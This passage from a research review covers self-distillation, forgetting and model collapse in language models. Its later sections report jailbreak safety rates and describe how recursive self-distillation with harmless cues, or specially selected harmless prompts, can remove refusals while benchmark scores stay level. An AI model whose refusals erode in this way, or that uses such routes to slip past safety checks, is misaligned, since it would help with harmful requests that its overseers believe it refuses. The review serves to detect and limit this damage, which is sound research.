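Filtering means keeping only the answers that pass a check, such as having the correct result. If P is the probability that an answer passes, the average direction becomes

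$$\sum_{y\ \text{passes}}\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{P}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{P}\nabla_\theta P=\nabla_\theta\log P$$

The first update therefore makes passing answers more common without favouring one passing answer over another. A filter that checks arithmetic doesn't directly train the model to change its name or manner, though the update can still affect both indirectly.

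In 2024, researchers began using rewording to protect against forgetting. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked a Llama 2 chat model to rewrite the existing answer to each training question in its own words. For mathematics, they kept the original answer whenever the model's version reached a different result. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on the original answers and another on the reworded ones, with nearly identical settings. Training on original examples of calling software functions lowered the model's score on a coding test from 13.4 to 9.8. Training on the reworded examples raised the score to 15.2, and the model also did slightly better at calling functions.

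In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, the extra context is a worked demonstration that only the teacher sees. In one test, GPT-4o wrote the demonstrations, which were answers to chemistry questions, so ordinary fine-tuning meant training directly on another model's text. The student, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, averaged 65.5 on six older benchmarks before training, 53.4 after ordinary fine-tuning and 64.5 after self-distillation. It also scored higher on chemistry after self-distillation (70.2) than after ordinary fine-tuning (66.2). The two methods differed most on following instructions, where the score fell from 74.3 to 35.3 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 66.8 with self-distillation.

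Putting a demonstration in the prompt changes the model's behaviour less than fine-tuning on demonstrations does. On a tool-use task, the model's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats with a demonstration in its prompt and 1.26 nats after fine-tuning. The prompted model still solved every example, compared with 42% without the demonstration. The student therefore learns from a version of itself that can do the task and has otherwise changed little.

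Self-distillation also largely preserved one aspect of style, the length of responses. The researchers trained a reasoning version of Olmo 3 on medical answers that contained no written reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning shortened its average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. Self-distillation shortened the average response only to 4,180 tokens and raised accuracy to 43.7%.

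Staying close to the original model is a disadvantage when the developer wants a large change. The same researchers found it difficult to turn a model that didn't write out its reasoning into one that did. The method also depends on the model's ability to learn from a demonstration in its prompt, and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning.

Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, give a theoretical reason why hints cause less forgetting. They treat reasoning as a path through a graph in which most steps are routine and a few are difficult, and the hint gives only the difficult ones. They prove that self-distillation with such hints updates only the choices at those steps. Fine-tuning on complete solutions updates every step and can overwrite what the model learned from an earlier task. The proof assumes that the model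 already handles the routine steps and that related tasks agree on the difficult ones, though real tasks may not.

### Own answers compared with another model's

If a model forgets because training moves it away from its original behaviour, text that is less like its own should cause more forgetting. Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Continually Post-Training Small Models via Synthetic Self-Distillation*, tested this on 23 datasets, mostly mathematical, each cut to the same number of tokens. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each dataset and measured the shift in its outputs as the KL divergence between the trained and original models. The rank correlation between this shift and the change in score on five other benchmarks was −0.85, so scores generally fell most in the models that had shifted furthest.

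This correlation can't show what caused the loss. Koh and colleagues measured the shift after training, and a large shift and a large loss could both result from the same damage. They therefore ran a second experiment with a single collection of mathematics problems and three kinds of answer:

- DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning and solution;
- R1's final solution without the long reasoning;
- the student's own solution, kept only if it was correct.

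Training on R1's full reasoning changed the student most and caused the most forgetting, in both mathematics and coding. R1's short solutions had intermediate effects. The student's own solutions changed it least, improved its mathematics and preserved its coding. Making the format of R1's text more like the student's helped, so who wrote the text matters less than how unusual it is for the student.

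A model can assign almost as high a probability to a closely related model's text as to its own. Koh and colleagues had larger Qwen2.5 models reword demonstrations for smaller ones, and the smaller models assigned much higher probability to these versions than to the originals. Rewording by stronger models from other families brought little improvement. However, the benefit for retention was modest. Across three student sizes and four training sets, the average score on 14 older benchmarks was 42.8 before training, 40.5 after ordinary fine-tuning and about 41.7 after training on the reworded text.

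Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents and mixed in chat answers to stop it forgetting how to be an assistant. The company found that Qwen3-8B's own answers preserved its chat abilities better than answers from Qwen3-32B, a larger model in the same family, but gave no figures for this comparison. Qwen3-8B's instruction-following score was 85% at the start, 45% after training on documents alone, and 79% when its own chat answers made up 30% of the mixture.

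In the clearest exception, *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models on their own correct answers, on correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B, or with reinforcement learning. The table shows how many percentage points the two smallest models each lost on other tasks, on average, with gains shown as negative numbers.

| Student | Trained on | Own answers | Llama-70B's answers | Reinforcement learning |
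|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Following instructions | 6.9 | 26.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | General knowledge | 34.6 | 28.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.3 | 24.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Following instructions | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | General knowledge | 14.0 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Arithmetic puzzles | 19.5 | 29.5 | 0.9 |

Training the student on its own answers caused less forgetting than training it on Llama-70B's in three of the six cases and more in the other three, so having the student write the text was not enough to reduce forgetting consistently.

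The important factor seemed to be how recently the model had written the text. Chen and colleagues also collected new answers from the current model at the start of each pass through the data. The two Qwen models they tested this way matched or exceeded ordinary fine-tuning's accuracy on the target task, with little or no forgetting. The filtering formula may explain this. On its first update, a model learning from its own correct answers moves in the same average direction as it would under the simplest form of reinforcement learning. After that, the saved answers come from an older version of the model, while reinforcement learning always uses answers from the current one.

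Their results also weaken the idea that shift alone explains forgetting. The correlation between the KL divergence and the loss on other tasks was only 0.52. Training on Llama-70B's answers sometimes moved a student further than training on the student's own answers, but caused less forgetting.

### Using own answers as replay

A developer can also leave the new training data as it is and add self-generated text purely to preserve old behaviour. Researchers call this replay. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, sampled text from a frozen copy of the model before training, then minimised

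$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

where λ sets how strongly the replay text counts. In the name example, suppose the new data contains the model's own name 20% of the time and the replay text contains it 90% of the time. The two pushes balance when the model gives its own name with probability

$$p=\frac{0.2+0.9\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

This is 0.55 if λ is 1 and about 0.84 if λ is 10, the value Marek and colleagues used in several experiments. A compromise is necessary only when the old and new data give different answers to the same question. If they cover different questions, a model with enough capacity can fit both.

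Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model on four arithmetic tasks in turn. It forgot each task as it learned the next unless training included replay of examples it had generated itself, in which case it retained all four. In a 205-million-parameter model, self-generated text preserved earlier learning as well as the real pre-training data did. Replay worked less well when the model had little capacity left. A 6-million-parameter model trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could learn more Spanish only by losing some of its English.

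One of their tests separates the effect of the replay text from the effect of what the model is trained to predict on it. They trained a small Llama assistant to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and used replay text either from Llama itself or from the data used to train OLMo 3. When the training treated each OLMo token as correct, replaying the OLMo text caused more forgetting than using no replay. When the training instead penalised departures from Llama's original probabilities, the OLMo text worked as well as Llama's own.

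Llama generated its replay text from only the marker that begins a document, and the output included article titles and computer code. Such text contains few conversations in which an assistant introduces itself, so training on it may preserve the model's general knowledge better than its name.

Replay can nevertheless protect abilities that the replayed examples don't cover. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to identify the stance of Chinese texts. Without replay, its accuracy on four unrelated tests fell by 4.3 points. It fell by 4.0 points when the replay covered only one older task, but rose by 1.1 when the model generated questions and answers for four older tasks, none of which was among the tests. Broad coverage therefore seems more useful than many examples of one kind.

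### When only the writer changes

Most of these comparisons change several factors at once, because text from another model differs from the model's own in who wrote it, what the model can learn from it and often how large the updates are. Piskorz and colleagues changed one factor at a time. Their students were models of 1 or 1.5 billion parameters, and their teachers were Llama and Qwen models of 7 or 8 billion, each given extra training in medicine, science or arithmetic. They used the same teacher to score every token, whether the student or the teacher had written the text. They also varied the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate.

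They measured forgetting in the Llama students on seven benchmarks outside the training task. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the students' average score changed by at most 1.3 points. At 0.00005, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Who wrote the training text made much less difference. In a finer sweep of learning rates on the arithmetic task, students trained on the teacher's text forgot slightly less in nearly every comparison. With forward KL, the students learned the new task about as well at the low rate as at the high one, so learning it didn't require much forgetting.

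Piskorz and colleagues checked several other explanations. The pattern held when they scored only one sampled token at each position and when they removed the usual limit on the size of updates. It also held on mathematics problems where the teacher's answers averaged 622 tokens instead of about 100, though they ran that test only once per setting. Student-written text did have one consistent advantage, which was that students trained on it scored 10–15 points higher on a harder version of the arithmetic task.

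Cho and colleagues found an even stronger effect of the learning rate in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learning the stance task. At a rate of 0.0000001, the model gained 12 points on the new task and kept 97% of its previously correct answers on the four unrelated tests. At 0.00001, it lost 2 points on the new task and kept only 33% of those answers. They did two training runs at each rate and used no replay.

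### A teacher that reasoned in Spanish

Who wrote the training text mattered more for style than for forgetting. Piskorz and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 students to answer science questions, using a 3-billion-parameter teacher from the same family. The teacher was given a correct demonstration and told to use Spanish. Only students that wrote their own training text and were trained with reverse KL avoided picking up the teacher's habit of answering in Spanish.

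The strength of each loss's push towards Spanish helps to explain this. Suppose the teacher would start an answer in Spanish with probability 0.95 and the student with probability 0.001. Forward KL pushes the logit for a Spanish opening up by about 0.95, but reverse KL pushes it up by only about 0.01, so under reverse KL the student keeps starting in English. When the teacher writes the text, the student is trained to continue in Spanish whichever loss is used, and that seems to be enough for it to adopt the language.

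*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* reports a similar leak. Its students sometimes began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text...", although they had been given no text. They had picked up the phrase from the teacher, which had been given one. The students wrote their own training answers, but the researchers used forward KL because it performed best, and in the Spanish test that combination passed on the habit. The researchers mostly removed the phrases by ignoring the first few tokens of each answer during training.

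A name may be harder to preserve than a language, though the Spanish experiment didn't test names. A Spanish-speaking teacher can continue an English sentence in English, but a teacher that calls itself Claude would give almost no probability to "Qwen" after "I am". Reverse KL would be slow to teach the student the word "Claude" if the student hardly ever used it, but the teacher's scores wouldn't support the student's own name either.

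### How far the findings agree

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate who writes the training text from which model the student learns to imitate. In plain fine-tuning, the student imitates whichever model wrote the text, so replacing R1's answers with the student's own also changes the model being imitated. Piskorz and colleagues kept the target fixed, so their students were learning to imitate another model even when they wrote all the text themselves. The zero average update therefore never applied to them. Their results show that student-written text doesn't by itself prevent forgetting, but not that a model forgets equally whether it imitates itself or a different model.

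Unequal learning rates probably explain some of the rest. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* chose each method's settings for the best score on the new task, so ordinary fine-tuning may have used larger updates than self-distillation. Chen and colleagues illustrated their argument with a simple simulation in which forward KL stands for fine-tuning and reverse KL for reinforcement learning. Forward KL forgot when its learning rate was 15 times that of reverse KL. When the rates were equal, it didn't forget, but it didn't learn the new task either.

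The learning rate can't explain everything. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama at a rate of 0.000005, half the lower rate in Piskorz and colleagues' experiments. The model still lost 28 to 39 points on other tasks when fine-tuned on Llama-70B's answers, but no more than 7.7 with either of the two reinforcement learning methods they tried. Learning rates are hard to compare across model sizes, and the two groups used different tests. But the advantage of newly written answers over saved ones appeared within a single study that used the same kind of filter and the same loss for both, and Piskorz and colleagues' results don't explain it.

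The learning rate determines how far each update moves the model, and the training text determines the direction. A developer who trains a model on Claude's answers at a low learning rate should expect its identity to still move toward Claude's, but more slowly. Lowering the rate is worth trying before self-distillation because it takes less compute. In the experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, self-distillation took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

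### Skills, refusals and character

Most of these studies measure skills such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, so they provide little direct evidence about character, though a few of their tests are more relevant. On TruthfulQA, which uses questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, the chemistry student's score fell from 47.9 to 36.8 after ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 46.5 after self-distillation. At the higher learning rate, and regardless of the source of the training text, Piskorz and colleagues' students did worse on a test of understanding emotions but slightly better on TruthfulQA and a test of social bias, a difference that a single score for "forgetting" would hide.

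Yang and colleagues came closest to a matched test of conduct. They measured how often the fine-tuned Llama 2 responded safely to harmful requests, with and without a jailbreak (added text designed to get past its refusals). An OpenAI model had written the Alpaca answers and GPT-4 most of those in OpenHermes, so for these two datasets the experiment compares training on another model's answers with training on Llama 2's own versions of them.

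| Training answers | Safe responses | Safe responses under jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 99.8% | 88.8% |
| Alpaca, as written | 86.5% | 52.7% |
| Alpaca, reworded by the student | 96.2% | 86.2% |
| OpenHermes, as written | 91.5% | 61.5% |
| OpenHermes, reworded by the student | 96.0% | 87.5% |

Rewording preserved most of the model's refusals and helped most under jailbreaks, but the results varied with the training data. When the model was trained on school mathematics problems, 54.8% of its responses under jailbreak were safe after training on the original answers, and only 65.6% after training on the reworded ones. Yang and colleagues identified safe responses by looking for keywords, so they may have counted some evasive or confused answers as refusals. Llama 2 is also an old model, and refusing harmful requests is a small part of character.

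None of these studies trained one copy of a model on its own answers and a matched copy on another model's, then tested both for their honesty, their values and the name they give. In Tang and Yen's experiment, students picked up the attitudes to risk of their cautious or less cautious teachers. This shows that another model's answers can change how a student behaves, but the experiment had no student trained on its own answers.

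Such a test would need to compare answers question by question, because gains and losses can cancel out in an average. In one of Cho and colleagues' experiments, average accuracy on four older tasks rose by only 0.05 points, although the model now got 3.56% of the questions wrong that it used to get right, and 3.61% right that it used to get wrong. A model's conduct could change in the same way, becoming more honest in some situations and less honest in others while its average score stayed the same.

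## How repeated training on own answers goes wrong

A model can remain largely intact after one careful round of training on its own answers. But developers increasingly repeat the process, using each version of the model to write or score the training data for the next. Small errors can then build up, often without lowering the scores developers usually check.

### Drift from sampling noise

Thinking Machines tested the simplest case by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own unaltered answers, sampled at a temperature of 1 using prompts from Tulu 3, a public chat dataset. In theory, the average update from such data is zero. But at every practical learning rate, the model became worse at following instructions. Gradually reducing the learning rate to zero eventually stopped the decline, but the model did not recover the lost performance.

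The company's suggested explanation is that the zero average never occurs in a real batch:

1. A batch contains a limited number of answers, so by chance its mix differs slightly from the model's own probabilities.
2. Training on the batch moves the model toward that mix.
3. The saved answers now come from a slightly older model, so the training is off-policy.
4. Further updates widen the gap, and small differences at each token add up over a long answer.

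If a model shows a trait with probability p, the share of answers showing it in a batch of n has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a name that the model gives 90% of the time, the standard deviation in a batch of 64 is 3.75 percentage points. Every other choice the model makes is subject to similar noise.

Training on saved answers should pull a model back when it drifts, but those answers are an incomplete record of the original model. A thousand answers to "What is your name?" show quite accurately how often it gave each name, but one long answer shows only one of the many it might have written, and training pulls the model toward that one. A fixed earlier checkpoint that scores every token also retains how likely the alternatives were, which helps explain why Thinking Machines recommends it as a teacher.

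*Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines this drift as forgetting. By its definition, a learner forgets if training on samples of its own predictions changes those predictions on average. Sanati, Lee and colleagues prove that an exact Bayesian learner doesn't forget in this sense, and they found some forgetting in every kind of neural network training they tested. Their theory explains why drift is normal but doesn't predict which abilities a model will lose.

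The damage can be small. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 800 of its own correct answers. Its scores on four mathematics benchmarks changed by between −3.8 and +2.1 points. They did not measure what name the model gave itself, so the effect of this training on identity claims is unknown.

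### Model collapse

The risk is greater when each generation of a model learns only from text written by the one before. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the term "model collapse" widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In early collapse, a model loses rare content, the "tails" of the original data. By late collapse, its output varies little and barely resembles that data. Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse mainly to training on finite samples, with further errors from models that can't represent the data exactly and from imperfect training.

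In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles and had it write a continuation of every 64-token passage. Each new generation of the model was then trained on the previous generation's continuations. Models trained this way became worse at predicting the original articles, but only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data. Later generations wrote more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval English church towers, the first generation trained on model output mentioned "St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires".

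Their models generated text with beam search, which looks for high-probability continuations instead of sampling at random. Some of the lost variety may therefore have come from beam search rather than retraining.

### How chance removes variety

A bell curve shows how finite samples alone can cause collapse. Suppose each generation draws 100 numbers from the previous generation's curve, then fits a new curve to them. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance divides the sum of squared deviations by n, the number of samples. On average, this gives a variance that is too small by a factor of 1 − 1/n. After k generations,

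$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^2]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^k\sigma_0^2$$

With n = 100 and k = 100, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

Dividing by n − 1 corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but it doesn't prevent collapse. Shumailov and colleagues used this corrected estimate in their proof that the variance eventually falls to zero. The average variance stays constant because it grows very large in a few runs while shrinking in most. After 100 generations, the median variance is about 36% of the original with the corrected estimate and about 13% with the uncorrected one. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) warns that an average over infinitely many hypothetical runs can hide collapse for this reason, which matters because a developer has only a few runs and often just one.

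Larger samples slow collapse considerably. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) showed in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that a bell curve takes roughly n generations to collapse when each generation draws n samples. Rare words disappear first. In one of their models of word counts, a word that appeared ten times in the original data has a 10–26% chance of surviving 100 generations, while one that appeared 1,000 times is almost certain to survive.

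The same reasoning applies to a name. Suppose a model gives its own name in 90% of answers, and each generation exactly copies the share in its training sample. The share drifts up and down until it reaches 100% or zero, and stays there. It has a 90% chance of ending at 100% and a 10% chance of ending at zero. With thousands of samples per generation, reaching either end would take thousands of generations, so a name that changes after a few rounds probably has another cause.

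### Adding to the original data

In early experiments on collapse, each generation's text usually replaced the data before it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with keeping all the earlier data. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories, had each model write a dataset of the same size, and trained a new model from scratch. Prediction error on the original kind of story rose with each generation when new text replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when they kept the original stories and all the later text.

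In a simplified linear model, adding each generation's data to the earlier data provably keeps the total error below a fixed limit. If each generation's data instead replaces the earlier data, every generation adds about the same amount of error, and the total grows without limit. When data accumulates, the new text is a shrinking share of the whole, so the error added by generation i shrinks in proportion to 1/i². The total error is then proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds about 1.65.

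The extra data alone doesn't explain the benefit of accumulating data. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained each generation on a growing dataset written entirely by the latest model, performance still fell, though more slowly. Their image models slowly worsened even with accumulated data and stopped producing details such as glasses.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the data that prevented collapse was also synthetic. It prevented collapse because it stayed fixed while the models changed. This suggests that keeping the first approved checkpoint's answers in the training data for every later round would help a developer preserve a character.

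### The debate in 2026

Some of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term for error that keeps growing over generations. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews a stricter result, "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. Both results can be true, because error can stay bounded without continuing to fall. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) cites later work suggesting that the outcome depends on how the model generates the data and how much human data remains.

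Collapse also depends on the learner. In *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, a mathematical model predicts that successive learners can settle on a stable, structured dataset. This suggests that collapse is not inevitable, but the networks in the model are much simpler than language models, so the result is little evidence that a real training run would avoid it.

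Liu and Han's *Break Step* (September 2026) casts doubt on some of the fastest reported losses by tracing rapid repetition to the random seed, a number that determines a program's random choices. When a developer sets one seed for a batch in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, every request receives the same random draws. This makes the same words more likely at the same positions in unrelated answers. If the developer reuses the seed after training, the next model is already more likely to produce those words, and the same draws make them more likely again.

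Liu and Han trained StableLM-2-1.6B for three generations on its own text and measured the share of four-word sequences that were unique. Each generation started from the original weights, so only the text carried over from one generation to the next.

| Seeds | Before training | After three generations |
|---|---|---|
| One shared seed, reused every generation | 98.1% | 15.2% |
| One shared seed, changed every generation | 98.1% | 95.5% |
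| A separate seed for each request, reused every generation | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| A separate seed for each request, changed every generation | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The shared, reused seed reduced the unique share to between 4.5% and 38% in seven models from five families. Giving each request its own seed kept it at 98% or higher. Training had also written the repetition into the weights, so one phrase still opened 46% of the StableLM model's answers after Liu and Han switched to separate seeds.

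A repeated seed doesn't explain every case of collapse. Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which makes no random draws, so the seed can't account for the decline they found. Without the repeated seed, five of Liu and Han's eight models still drifted slowly. The other three became incoherent within three generations, although their text contained as many unique phrases as before. A developer therefore needs to check whether the text makes sense as well as how varied it is.

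### Sharpening: common answers become more common

A developer who samples at a temperature below 1 adds a consistent push toward whatever the model already does most. If the model shows a trait with probability p, then at temperature T it shows the trait with probability

$$p'=\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T}+(1-p)^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model sampled at a temperature of 1 opens 70% of its replies by praising the question. At a temperature of 0.7, it does so in 77% of replies. If training reproduces that share and the developer samples at 0.7 again, the share rises to 85% in the second round and 92% in the third. A habit that starts in 30% of replies would fall to 23%, 15% and then 8%. The calculation assumes that the trait depends on a single choice and that training copies the samples exactly.

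Unlike sampling noise, this effect doesn't shrink with more data. A million answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7 would give the same 77%, only more precisely. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also found that error rose faster when they replaced the data with samples drawn at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.

Self-distillation can make a model's answers less varied, even at a temperature of 1. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, studied a method in which the teacher is given one of the student's correct answers while it scores the others. The shown answer is more likely to use a common approach than a rare one, and the teacher then gives higher scores to answers that resemble it.

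They derived the best possible result of this training. For two correct answers, y₁ and y₂, whose original probabilities have the ratio k, the new ratio is

$$k\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{1+\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{d}\big[i(y_1;d)-i(y_2;d)\big]\right)$$

Here d is the demonstration, and i(y; d) is the logarithm of the factor by which the demonstration multiplies the probability of answer y. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model.

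Suppose a model uses algebra in 70% of its correct solutions and geometry in 30%, and seeing either method multiplies the odds of using it by four. With no penalty, the log of the ratio of algebra to geometry rises by the expected difference, 0.7 ln 4 − 0.3 ln 4, or about 0.55. The ratio itself rises from 2.33 to about 4.1, so algebra makes up 80% of correct solutions. Another full round would raise that share to about 90%. The corresponding optimum for reinforcement learning keeps the ratio at 70 to 30, because both methods earn the same reward.

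Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared self-distillation with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, on four sets of science questions.

| Model and training | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B, GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B, self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

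The self-distilled models did better on a single attempt but gained less from further attempts, because their answers were more alike. In a separate puzzle about finding paths through a graph, self-distillation failed completely when the puzzle required less common routes. Showing the teacher more varied demonstrations, written by other trained versions of the model, didn't restore variety.

The usual measure of variety, the model's average uncertainty over the next token, did not detect this loss. On the science questions, average uncertainty was higher after self-distillation than after GRPO. A model can vary its wording while repeating the same approach, so it is more useful to sample many answers to each prompt and count the different approaches.

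### Losing expressions of doubt

Self-distillation can also make a model sound more certain without making it more accurate. Kim and colleagues counted words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe" in a reasoning model's answers to 100 mathematics problems. The model used about 183 of these words per answer when it worked alone and nine when its prompt included a full correct solution.

A model trained on answers written with the solution in the prompt copies their confidence but doesn't have the solution. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics test, one model scored 54.8% before training, 51.0% after fine-tuning on answers it had written unaided, and 20.2% after fine-tuning on answers it had written with the solution in its prompt. Both sets contained 800 correct answers by the same model, so neither authorship nor correctness explains the difference.

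On-policy training reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. When the student wrote the answers and a teacher that could see the solution scored them, the student's AIME score fell by about 40%. To test whether the loss of words expressing doubt contributed to the fall, Kim and colleagues penalized those words during ordinary reinforcement learning. The model's answers became shorter and its performance fell, though by less than under self-distillation.

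Repeated training made the problem worse. Kim and colleagues found that a teacher fixed at the original weights did less damage than one whose weights were slowly updated toward the student's. With an updated teacher, as the student becomes more confident, so does the teacher, which then trains the student to be even more confident.

The same habit can help on narrow tasks. Self-distillation improved results and shortened answers on a chemistry dataset with only six main types of question. A model that repeatedly sees the same kinds of problem needs little visible checking, but Kim and colleagues suggest that it needs more when problems are varied or unfamiliar.

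In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found similar losses in five Qwen3 and OLMo reasoning models, whose accuracy fell by up to 17% in relative terms. The students checked their work, changed direction and hedged less often, even after allowing for their shorter answers. A larger teacher model improved the students when it saw only what they saw, but giving it information they lacked reversed the gains. In this case, that extra information mattered more than whether the teacher was the student's own model.

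This failure can affect a model's character as well as its mathematical skill. A model that has learned to stop expressing doubt may give wrong answers more confidently than before. A check for this failure should count expressions of uncertainty and compare the model's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar problems.

### Progressive misalignment

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, October 2026) showed that repeated self-distillation can also remove a model's refusals. The researchers started with Qwen3 14B and Microsoft's open-weight Phi-4 14B. Both models initially refused or gave a safe answer to all 20 harmful prompts the researchers used.

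At each step, the model trained by self-distillation from a teacher, which was a copy of itself. Only the teacher's prompt contained a short cue, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". The model wrote its answers with the cue in the off-policy version and without it in the on-policy version. The updated model then became the teacher for the next step.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how often each model complied with the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, none of which was in the training set. Off-policy training with "Excellent" raised compliance from 31% to 97% in Qwen3 and from 26% to 94% in Phi-4. Qwen3 reached its level after 120 updates (six passes, with one update per prompt) and Phi-4 after 80 updates. Training with "I like Owls" raised Phi-4's compliance to as much as 89%.

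On-policy training caused smaller but still large increases in compliance, to 47–57% with "Excellent" and to 73% when Qwen3 trained with "I like Owls". The two versions differed in learning rate and direction of the KL divergence as well as in writer, so the gap can't be attributed to the writer alone. The control cue, "Do not help with my request", lowered compliance or left it about the same.

Another experiment replaced the fixed cue with feedback from a friendly user, played by a separate copy of Qwen3 8B instructed to accept refusals and not to press for compliance. This feedback still raised Qwen3 14B's compliance to as much as 64% off-policy and 55% on-policy.

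### Harmless prompts and larger models

Random harmless prompts did not cause misalignment on their own, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues found harmless prompts that did. They estimated how an update on each candidate prompt would change the model's preference for unsafe answers, then trained on the highest-scoring prompts. They also tested mixtures of five harmful and 15 random harmless prompts. The table shows compliance on SORRY-Bench, with "Excellent" as the cue in every trained case.

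| Training | Qwen3 14B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 26% |
| Selected harmless prompts, off-policy | 83% | 70% |
| Selected harmless prompts, on-policy | 53% | 70% |
| 25% harmful, 75% random harmless, off-policy | 72% | 90% |
| 25% harmful, 75% random harmless, on-policy | 14% | 75% |

Mixing in harmless prompts protected the model in only one of the four cases. The selection method used answers from a model that had already become misaligned, so prompts this damaging may be rare in an ordinary dataset. But because such prompts exist, a developer can't rule out the problem by reading the prompts and answers.

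The effect grew with model size. Across six Qwen3 models, off-policy training with "Excellent" slightly reduced compliance in the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) and raised it by 64 percentage points in the largest (32 billion). Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that larger models respond more strongly to text in their prompts, so the cue gives them a stronger training signal. They did not test models larger than 32 billion parameters.

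These figures show how bad the effect can become rather than what a typical run would produce, because for each set-up the researchers reported the checkpoint that was most misaligned on a validation set, after excluding models that had begun to write nonsense. SORRY-Bench also measures only whether a model complied. The increases were often smaller on StrongREJECT, which measures how harmful an answer is. Qwen3's StrongREJECT score did not rise significantly after on-policy training on selected harmless prompts.

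### Why a harmless cue might remove refusals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens, and that repeated training amplifies the change. The trained models differed from the original mainly at the start of their answers. Earlier research found that safety training also acts mostly on these opening tokens, so a small change there can turn a refusal into an answer.

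A simplified calculation shows why a moving teacher matters. Let ℓ be the log-odds of some opening, and suppose the cue always adds c to it. A student that fully matches its teacher in each of k rounds ends at

$$\ell_{\text{fixed teacher}}=\ell_0+c\qquad\qquad \ell_{\text{moving teacher}}=\ell_0+kc$$

With c = 0.2, an opening that starts at 1% rises to only 1.2% under a fixed teacher, however long training continues, but reaches about 36% after 20 rounds under a moving teacher.

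The experiments support this part of the explanation. Compliance didn't rise when the researchers froze the teacher at its original weights, and ordinary fine-tuning on the original model's 20 safe answers slightly reduced it. The harm therefore came from repeatedly updating the teacher, not from the first set of answers.

But the calculation doesn't explain why the models moved toward compliance. Adding "Excellent" or "I like Owls" to the prompt made the original models no more likely to comply, and sometimes less likely. If the cue's effect stayed constant, repeated training should have left refusals unchanged or strengthened them. So the effect must change as the weights change, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't yet know which properties of a cue cause this.

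The teacher here was safe at the start, unlike the teachers in experiments on subliminal learning, so testing it before the first round would not have revealed a problem.

### Detecting and limiting the damage

The misaligned models scored about as well as before on ordinary benchmarks of grade-school mathematics and instruction following, so developers need to test refusals separately between rounds, using requests that aren't in the training set. With enough further training, the answers became obvious nonsense, such as repetitions of the cue, but the models had become unsafe well before that.

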